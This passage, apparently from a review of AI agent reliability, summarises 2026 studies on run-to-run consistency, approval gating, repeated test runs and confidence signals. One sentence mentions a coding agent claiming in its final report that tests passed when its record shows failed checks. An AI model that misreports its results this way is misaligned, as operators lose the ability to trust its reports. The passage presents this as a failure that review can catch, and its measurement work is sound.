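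The cautious alternative is to have a person approve every important action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a level of autonomy at which a loan agent may collect credit and income data but pauses before each write to a system. It treats a claim to this level as false if the approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex. Sampling several proposals for each action could shorten the approval queue by sending people only the actions on which the proposals differ, but it would let through errors that the proposals share.

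### Repeating whole runs in a test environment

Bhandari and colleagues note that an agent on a user's own computer can't try a task several times in parallel, because there is only one computer. Operators should repeat whole runs in a test environment with invented customers and no outgoing email, and restore it to the same saved state before each run. Otherwise the second run may start with a refund already issued by the first, and the two will differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

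The software company Explyt runs its coding agent through such a test every night. In *AgentLens* (2026), Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues describe 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one mildly rude. Automatic checks test the result, and a language model reviews the complete record of each run. The reviews can catch problems that a pass mark would miss, such as the agent claiming in its final report that the tests passed when the record shows failed checks.

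An agent's total score can hide large changes on individual tasks. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a scientific simulator, reports that in one case the total score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across reruns, while 59% of the questions flipped between right and wrong. Small improvements are also hard to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical variation they saw, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine full benchmark runs for each version of an agent, and a one-point gain takes 36.

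### Consistency as part of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats variation between runs as a fault, as engineers do for flight software and reactor controls. The paper measures this variation separately from accuracy, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. An operator can send the first agent's known problem tasks to a person, but can't do this for the second agent because it could fail on any task.

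To measure outcome consistency, they give each task a score of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of its runs that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way, even if they all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The following two agents have the same accuracy:

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance that eight runs of a random task all succeed |
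|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 1.00 | 90% |
| Succeeds in 90% of runs on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 43% |

The 43% is $0.9^8$, which assumes independent runs. The second agent would need a success rate of 98.7% per run to have a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Small tests make an agent with a 90% success rate look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, its measured consistency would average 0.71.

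Trajectory consistency compares both the mix of actions in each run and their sequence. If one run looks up the order, reads the policy and pays, and another reads the policy first, then looks up the order and pays, the mix is identical and scores 1. The sequence scores only 0.33, because turning one into the other takes two edits to a sequence of three actions. Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls. If a task costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the score for cost alone is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61.

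Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low even for recent models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. The combined reliability score covers consistency, robustness to disruptions, and how well agents predict their own failures. Over two years of releases, it rose much less than accuracy. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models kept their default settings, so some of the differences between models may come from sampling.

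They accept that varied routes may be fine in open-ended creative work, and suggest leaving out trajectory consistency for such tasks. They also argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on how autonomous it is. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

Real agents fall between the two in the table. Bjarnason and colleagues report how many issues two coding agents solved in five attempts. The columns in brackets show what would happen if every issue had the average success rate:

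| Agent | Average run | At least one of five | (If all equal) | All five | (If all equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | (87.9%) | 15.5% | (0.5%) |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | (99.4%) | 49.1% | (10.3%) |

Both agents solve some issues nearly every time and others almost never. Raising an average success rate to the fifth or eighth power can therefore badly underestimate how often five or eight runs all succeed. An operator should instead run each task several times and count the successes. If a task succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimated chance that $k$ runs all succeed is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimated chance that three runs all succeed is 47%.

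### When disagreement between runs predicts failure

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, uses the same kind of variation as a warning sign. Four models, run as agents, each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the agents could search, retrieve a text or finish. Mehta called a question consistent if the ten runs took at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they took four or more.

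| Model | Accuracy, consistent | Accuracy, inconsistent | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

The last two columns apply if the system answers only when three runs give the same answer. This rule helped three of the models far more than a vote over three runs, which added at most two points. But with Claude, the rule would refer 382 of every 1,000 questions, including about 270 that a single run would have answered correctly.

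For Gemini, agreement among three answers barely helped, but the number of different action sequences was a good warning sign, with an AUROC of 0.78. The best measure for each of the other models had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.71. These figures may be slightly high because Mehta chose each model's best measure using the same questions used to calculate its AUROC.

Variation and errors are related partly because hard questions produce more of both. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship stayed strong for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. This matters less to an operator than to a researcher, because variation can still flag hard questions that nobody identified in advance. Repeated errors are a bigger problem. For Claude, 61% of the wrong majority answers were on questions where its runs were consistent.

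Watching only the start of a run doesn't work well either, because knowing where runs diverge doesn't tell us whether one will fail. Yagubyan found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps and recommends monitoring those steps. But in Mehta's data, agreement at the second step predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60.

Mehta also ran the four models on 50 software tasks, five times each. The models ranked in the same order of variability as before, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This supports the idea that some models are steadier than others across different kinds of work. But success rates are available for only ten of the tasks and three of the models, so the experiment doesn't test whether consistent runs are more often right, or whether answering only when three runs agree would help a coding agent.

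On some tasks, an agent's stated confidence in a single run may predict errors as well as repeated runs do. Mehta found that stated confidence predicted errors hardly better than guessing (0.48 to 0.55). But in *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that confidence stated at the last step of one run had an average AUROC of 0.85 on long web-research tasks and expert-level questions. It beat the discrete semantic entropy of eight full runs in four of six comparisons. The two studies used different models and tasks, so an operator should test stated confidence before resorting to eight runs.

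Halfway through a run, however, none of the signals that Li, Yu and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, partly because research agents often abandon one line of search and try another. Restarting an agent that finished with low confidence worked better than interrupting it midway. Restarting suits research, where a failed run changes nothing, but it may not undo the damage when an agent types commands that alter files. For those agents, confidence at the halfway point was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78.

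### Randomness, unclear instructions and changing plans

An operator who knows that runs disagree still doesn't know what to fix. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of this disagreement in agents that operate a desktop computer. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

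To test randomness, they ran three smaller models at temperature zero with batch-invariant software. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. None became fully repeatable, probably because the desktop itself varied a little between runs. For larger models, they tested cosmetic changes to the desktop, clearer instructions and reused plans:

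| Share of tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, without specific feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
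| Clarified instructions and a plan refined from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, and specific feedback after a failure helped more. Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. These gains are probably close to the best case, because they relied on information that a deployed system does not have. The researchers used the scoring scripts to clarify the instructions, the simulated user who gave feedback had access to the evaluation, and the planner had data on which earlier runs had succeeded.

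The right response depends on the cause of the variation. Fixed seeds and batch-invariant software help with debugging. Before deploying an agent with greedy decoding, an operator should check that it doesn't lower the success rate. If the agent keeps choosing different plans for a clear request, the operator can write down a procedure that has worked and test whether following it helps.

When a request is unclear, the agent should ask the person who made it to clarify. If a customer who bought two laptops writes "refund my laptop", some runs may refund one and some the other. Fixing the seed won't reveal which laptop the customer meant, and a reviewer who sees only the disagreement can't tell either. The operator can check whether the unclear request caused the disagreement by naming the laptop in the request and repeating the runs in the test environment. If the runs now agree, the agent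 should have asked the customer before it proposed a refund.
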